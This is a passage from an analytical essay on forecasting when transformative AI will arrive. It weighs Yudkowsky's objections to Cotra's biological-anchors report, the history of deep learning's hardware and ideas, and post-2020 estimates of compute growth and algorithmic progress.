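One commenter on his reply, who had worked on tests of language ability, raised a problem Yudkowsky had hardly mentioned. Developers could train GPT-3 because so much text already existed, but nobody knew what data would teach a model to do scientific research, or whether ordinary text contained enough information. Kokotajlo replied that a company spending $10 billion on compute could spend another billion on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The commenter answered that money helps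 only if someone knows what data to collect.

Karnofsky considered this one of the most compelling objections to Cotra's method, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He kept his dates because he expected developers to put far more effort into data once they had plenty of compute. That is plausible, but compute forecasts are supposed to avoid such guesses about human ingenuity.

### Platt's law

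Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, and Platt's law holds that people always forecast strong AI to be thirty years away. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA audience in 1993 that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, and mentioned Platt in the same speech. Yudkowsky suspected that Vinge's thirty-year forecast was partly a joke, and preferred his other statement, that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

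The law fits some well-known forecasts better than others:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date for AI | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 | About 1988 | 10 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Common by about 2038 | 50 |
| Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2040 | 42 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |

The median wait is thirty years, but the waits range from ten to fifty. Moravec's forecast also moved by only two years in a decade, from 2038 to 2040, whereas Platt's law implies it should have moved by ten.

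Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI, compared the law with a larger collection of predictions and at first thought it held up well for a half-joking rule. After Karnofsky disagreed, Barnett fitted a trend line, which predicted a wait of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out every prediction for a date after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the median wait was 25 years. Alexander concluded that forecast dates had moved later by about a year each year since 1960, but that the pattern wasn't obvious in forecasts made after 1980 alone.

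Yudkowsky suggested that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date its users found reasonable. But Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had studied the same report and expected transformative AI within fifteen. Alexander changed several inputs to suit his own opinions and got 2065 instead of 2052. He had assumed faster progress in algorithms but also slower progress in chips and smaller budgets, so his changes partly cancelled out. The model's users don't have to arrive at thirty years, but they can get anything from fifteen years to forty out of it, so they are relying heavily on their own judgement.

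Karnofsky argued that the history supported his own position. He read Moravec as predicting AI between 2010 and 2020, and compared this with the common view in 1988 that AI was too far off to think about. If AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as he thought Yudkowsky expected, then Moravec had done extremely well for someone forecasting a technology decades ahead with no plan for building it. In that case, "a few decades" would also have been a good answer for most of the time people had been giving it.

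This is a good reply to the charge that Cotra was in bad company, but it doesn't establish that Moravec's method was sound, since an unsound method can still produce a good date. Platt's law is similarly weak evidence on the other side. It's only a reason to check whether a forecaster has worked backwards from a comfortable answer. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character mentions a better test, which is to apply the same method to earlier years and see whether the date moves. He says Cotra's method would still have pointed to around 2050, and Yudkowsky replies only that such forecasts have never worked.

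### Whether uncertain people should move towards 2050

Humbali, a character Yudkowsky invented to demand more humility, argues that anyone unsure of their own forecast should move it towards Open Philanthropy's. Someone who expects AGI well before 2050 has concentrated their probability in fewer years, so their distribution has lower entropy, meaning it expresses less uncertainty. Humbali reasons that if they might be wrong, they should spread the probability out, which makes the median later.

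Yudkowsky answers with an even more spread-out forecast, which puts the median 50,000 years from now because humans have already existed for about that long without building AGI. That distribution has very high entropy, but it leaves only about a 1 per cent chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Spreading probability over more years can therefore produce a very bold prediction about the years that matter.

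Commenters found other faults in Humbali's argument. Adele Lopez pointed out that a person's probability distribution should already include their doubts, so there is no reason to count them again. Rafael Harth added that people who lose confidence in an argument should return to the estimate they held before they heard it, which needn't be a late date such as 2050.

More uncertainty can also make a forecast earlier. If one person spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the years from 2041 to 2060, their median is 2050. A less certain person who spreads it evenly over 2022 to 2060 has a median of 2041.

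Yudkowsky wins this argument, but Open Philanthropy hadn't taken the other side. He said that the foundation didn't argue like Humbali and that he had in mind someone he had recently met. Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's report didn't oblige people to change their minds if they expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, but he thought those people lacked strong arguments.

He did believe that the burden of proof lay with people who predicted early dates. One commenter replied that this made sense for someone who only wanted to know the date, but that someone who had to prepare for AGI should perhaps do the opposite, because people easily put off preparing for anything a generation away. Karnofsky, whose median was 2060, agreed and said that he often acted as though ten to fifteen years remained, which was much closer to what Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

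### What they disagreed about that events could test

Yudkowsky's arguments don't justify his advice to throw the calculation out. They support a narrower claim, that the compute AGI requires depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict, so a date based on the brain deserves no special weight over other people's estimates. Open Philanthropy's claim also holds only in a narrower form. If networks like those of 2020 keep improving with compute, Cotra's calculation gives a date by which transformative AI is probably possible, and better methods can make it possible sooner.

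Alexander ended up near this middle position, mainly because of Christiano's survey and Shulman's view that ideas tend to appear once there is enough compute for them. He wrote that the report had changed his beliefs by more than "literally zero". The change was small because he already expected AGI in roughly the 2050s.

Several of their disagreements are about things that people can observe:

- Shulman thought that growth in compute explained most progress in AI, and that many of the important ideas followed from it. Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone could have predicted the ideas behind deep learning, however well they knew the hardware trends.
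- Cotra treated better algorithms as a fairly steady fall in the compute needed for a task. Yudkowsky thought that new methods could do things the old ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of compute.
- Karnofsky expected that networks not far from those of 2020 would probably be enough for transformative AI, given much more compute and time to improve them. Yudkowsky expected them to stop improving well short of that.
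- Yudkowsky thought that if AGI took until 2040, developers would reach it by a route that nobody in 2021 knew how to take. Karnofsky wouldn't have bet on a new method dominating AI by then.
- Cotra's median was about 2050 and Karnofsky's about 2060, while Yudkowsky's was well before 2050.
- Yudkowsky thought that nobody should count on more than about two years' warning of AGI. Karnofsky thought that compute trends could give people useful limits on the date decades in advance.

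## Whether hardware or ideas brought deep learning

Researchers had deep learning's central algorithm by 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation. The algorithm calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to the error in its output, so that gradient descent can correct the weights. By 1989 Yann LeCun had used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. But neural networks didn't become the dominant approach in computer vision until 2012. If Shulman was right that compute explains most progress and leads to many of the ideas, researchers were mainly waiting for faster machines. Yudkowsky's view implies that they also needed ideas that hardly anyone could have foreseen from the hardware.

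### Old methods on graphics cards

The closest thing to an experiment on this question is *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), in which Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland asked whether the field's recent refinements were necessary. They used ordinary backpropagation, many wide layers and distorted copies of the training images, and trained the network on graphics cards (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. It misread 0.35 per cent of the digits in the standard test, a record. A 2003 network with a single hidden layer had misread 0.70 per cent. The group described training such big networks on ordinary processors as "next to impossible". In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they reported that GPUs trained them more than 50 times faster. If computing power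 doubles every eighteen months, ordinary processors would take more than eight years to make up that difference.

Photographs are much harder to classify than digits. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A program failed on a photograph if the right label wasn't among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Their network, now known as AlexNet, was a much larger version of LeCun's design, in which the same small feature detectors scan the whole image. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each.

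OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives an estimate of the compute, assuming that the cards ran at a third of their top speed:

2 × (1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

A good personal computer in 2000 could perform roughly 10^9 FLOP/s, so it would have needed about 16 years to do the work. The fastest supercomputer that year could have done it in a day or two, but its owners had little reason to lend it for neural network research. The hardware case therefore depends on cheap computing rather than the fastest machine. Moravec had argued similarly when he blamed AI's slow progress on programs being limited to about 1 MIPS.

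Speed also helps only if a program can use it, and a graph of computing power doesn't show which programs will be able to. Moravec told Hanson that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the computer on his desk, because the processors spent so long exchanging data. Neural networks suit graphics cards much better, since training them consists mostly of large multiplications that a card can do in parallel.

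### What the graphics cards couldn't supply

In a deep network, the correction signal tends to fade on its way back from the output. If each layer passes on only a quarter of it, ten layers weaken it about a millionfold, and the first layers hardly learn. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way around this. They trained one layer at a time to model its input, without labels, and used the resulting weights as the starting point for backpropagation. Yudkowsky dates the deep learning revolution to this work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that before then, "deeper neural networks simply didn't work", and that researchers kept their networks small mainly for this reason, not for lack of compute.

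The 2010 digits result is evidence against his view. Cireşan and colleagues knew about the fading signal, but they skipped the layer-by-layer training and got a deep network to work by running ordinary backpropagation for long enough. AlexNet didn't need layer-by-layer training either. The 2006 method gave people a reason to return to deep networks, but more computing power and data soon made it unnecessary.

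AlexNet did need other ideas. The most important, in its designers' opinion, was a simpler rule for each unit's output. The older S-shaped functions flatten out for large inputs, which weakens the correction signal. AlexNet's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. On a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with this rule reached a given error six times faster than one with the older function. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks otherwise. If hardware speed doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold speedup equals about four years of progress, so without this idea a similar result might have come a few years later.

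Faster hardware wouldn't have prevented overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, enough to overfit badly even with 1.2 million photographs. Its designers cropped and mirrored the photographs to produce 2,048 variants of each. They also used dropout, a new technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that units can't rely on particular others.

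They also needed ImageNet. Most earlier collections of labelled photographs had tens of thousands of images, while ImageNet had 15 million, which its creators gathered from the web and paid people online to label. This dataset was a separate contribution from faster chips and from the kind of conceptual breakthrough that McCarthy was waiting for. Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s: the datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen poor starting weights and the wrong output function. The last two reasons concern ideas, but small ones that researchers could find by trial and error once they had enough computing power.

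Hardware explains some later ideas less well. OpenAI's list of important results that needed little compute includes the variational autoencoder of 2013, which generates new examples that resemble its training data. The original experiments took less than 5 × 10^14 FLOP, which a good personal computer in 2000 could have done within a week. A compute forecaster can reply that few people were looking for such methods while neural networks were out of fashion, but the hardware would have allowed the discovery more than a decade earlier.

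The transformer is a more mixed case. Training it took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which also appeared in 2017. So the idea didn't depend on the largest machines of the time. But the same training would have taken a personal computer from 2000 about 250 years.

### The 107 models of the Netflix Prize

Yudkowsky's best historical evidence comes from a contest to predict film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,000 films. It offered $1 million for a program that predicted further ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own, Cinematch. A team from AT&T Labs led after the first year and won a $50,000 interim prize. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) describes the team's entry as a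 combination of 107 sets of predictions. Some came from finding films that the same viewers rated similarly, and others from scoring films and viewers on hidden factors, such as how serious a film was.

Yudkowsky says the team didn't train one larger model, as a deep learning team might, because in 2007 nobody had a reliable way to turn a lot of extra compute into more accurate predictions. Averaging many different models to cancel out their errors was about the best anyone could do.

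The team's figures support him. *BellKor Algorithm Overview* (2008) quotes the team's technical report, in which a blend of three sets of predictions had an error of 0.8793, about 7.6 per cent better than Cinematch. Blending eleven sets gave an improvement of 8 per cent, and blending all 107 gave 8.43 per cent, so the last 96 added less than half a percentage point. The team advised other researchers to look for substantially different approaches rather than refine a single one. According to Murray's *Netflix Prize* (2016), Netflix later adopted versions of two of the contestants' methods but decided that the full ensemble behind the final winning entry wasn't worth using.

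But extra compute does unusually little to improve predictions of film ratings. Netflix had chosen a dataset that fitted into a laptop's memory, and people's ratings vary with their mood in ways that no program can predict. Chess programs had been playing better with more compute for decades, because they could search more moves. The 2010 result showed that larger networks would also have recognised digits better in 2007 if anyone had been able to train them. AlexNet's winning entry also averaged seven networks, and a single network had a higher error of 18.2 per cent, so averaging still helped after there was a better way to use compute.

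The contest is better evidence about what people believed. Yudkowsky points out that the leading contestants already favoured learning from large amounts of data over programming in human knowledge, which is the general outlook behind deep learning. They also had a clear score to improve and a million dollars to win, but they didn't end up with large networks trained by gradient descent. Someone who had adopted that outlook in 1988 would have had even less to guide their choice of method.

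### Why the compute trend changed after 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months after that. In late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a separate group of very large models appeared that used about a hundred times more compute than ordinary models of the time. The estimates for the early period rest on only 19 systems, but OpenAI had found a similar break in a smaller sample. OpenAI had also noticed that the booms and slumps in AI funding before 2012 hardly affected the trend.

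Training compute grew 300,000-fold in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Chips improving at their usual pace, doubling every eighteen months, would have given about a tenfold increase. Graphics cards and specialized chips contributed, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The growth in training compute after 2012 complicates Shulman's argument because it was partly an effect of ideas. Cheap compute made AlexNet possible, and AlexNet then gave companies a reason to buy far more compute. If researchers had found no method that improved with size, training compute would probably have stayed close to its old trend, however cheap chips became. A forecaster who counts all of the growth as a hardware trend therefore gives hardware too much credit.

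### Who foresaw the method

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made the clearest forecast before AlexNet. At a meeting in London on 31 October 2009, he sketched a possible early 2020s, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Desktop computers would reach a petaFLOP/s. Researchers would understand how the brain learns from reward and would have powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks, the many-layered networks that Hinton trained one layer at a time. Some groups would then get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.

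Legg gave his reasoning in his end-of-year post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He plotted the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years and expected 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. (The first such machine on the official ranking appeared in 2022.) He had also read that graphics cards made training deep belief networks about a hundred times faster. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to delay AGI any longer and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several related methods would serve as an AGI's cortex. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain's reward system worked.

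Legg gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported these figures that December. In the comments on Legg's post, Shulman questioned the narrow range and said that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert on both AI and the mind, disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. Two years later Legg wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things, but no single system combined them.

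Legg was right about many-layered networks, graphics cards and learning from reward, which DeepMind later combined in its game-playing programs. He was less specific about the training method. He listed deep belief networks alongside several methods hardly anyone uses now, and ordinary backpropagation soon replaced the layer-by-layer training that defined these networks. Still, he published his forecast before the evidence was available, and he reached it by adding a view about algorithms to a compute trend from which he had inferred only that hardware would stop being the obstacle.

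The researchers who built the networks also expected more compute to improve results, although they made no long-range forecast. Cireşan and Schmidhuber's group demonstrated this effect in 2010. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

Gwern Branwen later argued, in a comment quoted under *Are we in an AI overhang*, that deep learning had been "easy to predict" for anyone who accepted the view of neural networks and scaling held by Schmidhuber, Moravec, Sutskever and a few others. Moravec doesn't belong on that list, since in 1998 he preferred more specialized designs to neural networks. Branwen also chose his forecasters after learning who had been right. Yudkowsky described this kind of hindsight when he predicted that someone in 2040 would claim that everything since 2020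 had happened on trend, even though no one in 2020 had known which trend to watch.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

After deep learning succeeded, its supporters turned the hardware case into general rules. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew his from seventy years of AI research. He observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but then holds progress back, and that methods that can use far more computation eventually win. He named search and learning as two such methods and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. As early as the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat programs that used expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

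Sutton still left people an important job, designing "meta-methods", general procedures that discover the complicated contents of the world for themselves. He also wrote that progress came when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means covers most of what Yudkowsky thought nobody could predict. Even in vision, Sutton's own example, some human knowledge survived. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose LeCun's kind of network because it makes "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The bitter lesson is good advice about which research to back, but it gives no dates and doesn't distinguish neural networks from other kinds of learning.

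Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he wrote in 2020 after GPT-3 appeared, is more specific. In a passage reprinted in *Does future of AI belong to deep pockets* (2020), he described intelligence as "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms" applied to varied experience at a scale nobody could yet reach. He expected the networks to become steadily more intelligent as computing power grew. Many people had expected GPT-3's extra size to bring little benefit. Branwen said the result surprised him too, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that deep learning had been easy to predict.

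Branwen's hypothesis gives human ideas a smaller role than Sutton's lesson does, but it still requires a network that keeps improving as it grows. He conceded that even in 2015 the hypothesis had looked very doubtful, partly because researchers first needed something to scale. Two years after GPT-3, he concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it was holding up.

Sutton has since questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn by imitating what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying too heavily on human knowledge. On this view, GPT-3's success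 doesn't fully vindicate the bitter lesson, though many supporters of scaling cite the two together.

### What a compute graph could show in 2000

A forecaster with only a graph of the price of computing could have predicted the hardware fairly well. Assuming 10^9 FLOP/s for about $1,000 in 2000 and a doubling every eighteen months, the forecaster would have expected roughly 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the same price by 2012. The two cards that trained AlexNet provided about twelve times as much for that price. The forecaster would therefore have expected a graduate student to be able to afford an AlexNet-sized training run in about 2017, five years later than it happened.

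A graph of training compute would have done much worse. If the trend that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010 had continued, notable systems would have reached AlexNet's training compute in about 2030 and GPT-3's after 2060. Counting the systems of 2010 and 2011 as part of the old trend moves the first date to about 2024, still twelve years after AlexNet appeared. In any case, nobody in 2000 seems to have drawn such a graph.

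The forecaster could also have guessed what sort of method would succeed. Yudkowsky himself thought that people could have ruled out support vector machines, then a popular learning method, as a route to AGI because extra compute soon stopped improving their results. A successful method would have to keep benefiting from more compute. In 2000, that still left search, simulated evolution, detailed models of the brain and neural networks. To choose neural networks trained by gradient descent, the forecaster would have needed a view about algorithms that most AI researchers didn't yet hold.

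## Whether new ideas can be counted as savings in compute

Cotra dealt with this problem by assuming that better algorithms, whatever they turned out to be, would steadily reduce the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thought this hid what matters most, because a new method may use compute quite differently from the one it replaces. By late 2026, several years of data could be compared with her growth rates, and a few experiments bore on his objection.

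### Forecast and fact since 2020

The current rate for chips in this table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated in November 2026.

| | Cotra's forecast in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026 |
| Compute per dollar | Up about 1.3-fold a year | Up about 1.5-fold a year since 2023 |
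| Length of training runs | No separate forecast | Up about 1.4-fold a year |
| Compute in the largest run | 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 |
| Savings from better algorithms | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year | About threefold a year on several estimates |

Cotra's forecast of compute for 2025 was very good. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. Cotra expected developers to spend more than they did but to get less compute for each dollar. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023 but was still below $1 billion in July 2026. xAI must therefore have got more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for Grok 4, while Cotra had expected 4 × 10^17.

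Other forecasters did much worse than Cotra on cost. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was about $400 million, which is already more than they expected for 2050. Cotra's figure for 2025 was two or three times too high, while the superforecasters' was about ten times too low.

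Developers could have afforded a billion-dollar run by then. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and GPT-4.5 cost about a twentieth of that. Anthropic's compute spending grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Longer training runs account for part of the growth in compute. A developer who runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the compute and pays about twice as much, so the cost already reflects longer runs. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

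Cotra made her largest error on algorithms, where she deliberately chose a slower rate of progress than her evidence suggested. Five years of progress reduce the compute requirement about fourfold at 30 per cent a year, but about 240-fold at threefold a year. At the faster rate, researchers would also have reached by 2026 the thousandfold limit she set on savings for the medium-horizon anchor.

### Reconciling the growth rates

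In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander blames this error for most of the difference between Cotra's date and the earlier dates that people gave in 2026. The 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that he sets against her 3.6 comes from multiplying 3.6-fold growth in actual compute by a threefold saving from algorithms. (That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence.)

His figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 re-ran a model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had published in 2023. Davidson started from Cotra's framework and added feedback. In this model, as Alexander explained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, impressive AI systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI gradually takes over research on algorithms and chips. Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043.

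Davidson's model treats ideas as a product of research labour. In one of his illustrations, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy discoveries have been made and a doubling takes a hundred times as much labour, or 4 million researcher-years. But a developer with enough compute to train an AGI can run about 100 million copies of it, which finish the work in weeks. An insight theorist would object that some discoveries don't become more likely just because more people are looking for them. Davidson's model has a parameter for bottlenecks, but it covers tasks that AI can't speed up, such as building chip factories, rather than ideas that nobody thinks of.

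Crox's figures gave growth of about 12-fold a year, compared with an original 2.5-fold. He and Alexander agree on the threefold saving from algorithms, so the difference between his 12 and Alexander's 10.7 comes from actual compute. A forecaster who measures training runs directly finds that compute grows four to five times a year, and four times the threefold saving is 12. Multiplying separate estimates for growth in spending (2.6-fold) and chip performance per dollar (1.35-fold) gives about 3.5, close to the 3.6 implied by Alexander's figure.

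The two figures for the original forecast differ because the figure of 2.5 seems to leave out most of the fall in chip prices. If chips improve by 40 per cent a year, 2.5 becomes 3.5. Cotra's own assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor average about 3.4-fold growth a year from 2020 to 2040, so 3.6 is a fair summary of her forecast, although she expected fast growth until 2025 and much slower growth afterwards. Her forecast for actual compute was about right up to 2025.

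Epoch AI's current figures are higher still. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth the group measures directly. Algorithms add a threefold saving each year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

Alexander puts the distance that AI had to travel from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and a requirement of 10^35. The crossing-date formula gives:

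12 / log(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Correcting both rates moves the forecast for AGI from about 2042 to about 2032, or 12 years after 2020. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives a wait of 13 years, while correcting only the growth of actual compute gives 18. This supports Alexander's view that algorithms were the main problem. But the 12-year figure also assumes that spending keeps growing at its recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the cost of a single training run from a few million dollars in 2020 to roughly $200 billion in the early 2030s.

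Crox's re-run gives a mean date of 2030 for AI that can automate the whole economy. His central scenario puts it in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035. Alexander presents 2030 as the result of putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, but those rates explain only about half of the change. Crox's version of the model started with a date of 2040, and the growth rates alone moved it to late 2034.

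The rest came from a lower compute requirement. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute the remaining tasks would take. This cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He replaced an estimate based on the brain with one based on what existing AI systems could do, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would accept as evidence. But Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent guess is very rough.

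### Estimates of the yearly saving

Researchers measure an algorithm's savings by how many times more compute an older method needs to match its performance. If the old method needs C and the new one needs C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f. To express progress as a steady yearly rate, researchers have to assume that f is about the same whether C is large or small.

The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition between 2012 and 2019 is about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found a saving of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. Alexander argues that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress because their target, AlexNet's accuracy, was easy to reach by 2019 and researchers had already found most of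 the available savings. He says progress on harder tasks was much faster.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month figure with two others. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a threefold gain a year, or a halving every seven and a half months, from the cost of running open models of a given ability, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, found savings somewhat above earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

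The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho's team measured the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of using one. A developer can make a model cheaper to use by training a smaller one for longer, which may not save any training compute.

Other methods give very different answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which analyzes the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. On one way of weighting the data, it finds that the compute needed to reach a given level halved every two months. This is a rate for catching up with abilities that other models already had, and some of the models trained with little compute may have learned from the outputs of models trained with more.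 In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the amount of data and the size of the model fixed and found a saving of only 1.6-fold a year.

These rates lead to different waits for the same gap of 10^12:

| Yearly saving | Source | Wait if actual compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's forecast | 15 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 13 years |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 10 years |
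| 60-fold | MIRI | 5 years |

If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Cotra's low rate for algorithms delays the date by only about five years compared with the usual threefold estimate. The low rate matters more in her own model because she expected actual compute to grow more slowly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho himself wrote that only a handful of people truly understand how significant software progress is.

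### The GPT-2 backtest

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's rate by applying it to the past, and he thought the results were plainly false. If the compute needed for a task halves every two years, methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice its compute. By the same reasoning, a Go program built with the technology of 2006 should have been able to play at professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. The methods of 2006 should also have been able to match any feat of deep learning in 2021 with about fifty times more compute.

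In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character replies that its model fits the past very well, and Yudkowsky leaves the character's explanation blank because he can't predict what it would be. Cotra answered in the comments that she thought a good team could have matched a GPT model a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. But her definition of the requirement gives the team two to five years to invent what it needs, so a team that started in 2016 could have invented the transformer along the way, as researchers at Google did in 2017. Her definition therefore avoids the test as Yudkowsky set it by assuming the team would have come up with the most important idea anyway.

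In November 2025, a group led by researchers at MIT published an experiment close to the one he had described. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly.

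They first removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time, such as its way of marking each word's position, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of these improvements saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together, including the change from LSTM to transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total when the real total was 7.9-fold. The savings in these small experiments were all far below the 22,000-fold saving that Ho's team had reported.

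They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, and measured how quickly each improved with compute. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. For both kinds of network, the loss followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however good the model was, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's therefore has to rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to keep up. The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute.

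The measurements show the same thing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Ho's team had estimated a 60-fold saving from the same change, and another study had estimated 20-fold to 50-fold at a similar scale. All of these figures are well above twofold, so Yudkowsky was right to object to that estimate.

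But this result doesn't show that new methods and extra compute aren't interchangeable. In these experiments the LSTM kept improving steadily, and enough compute would have made up for its disadvantage. However, lower loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and Yudkowsky's test was about matching GPT-2's performance.

### One rate or one idea

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 and could account for a total saving in compute of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The change to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out with its Chinchilla model in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88 per cent of the total.

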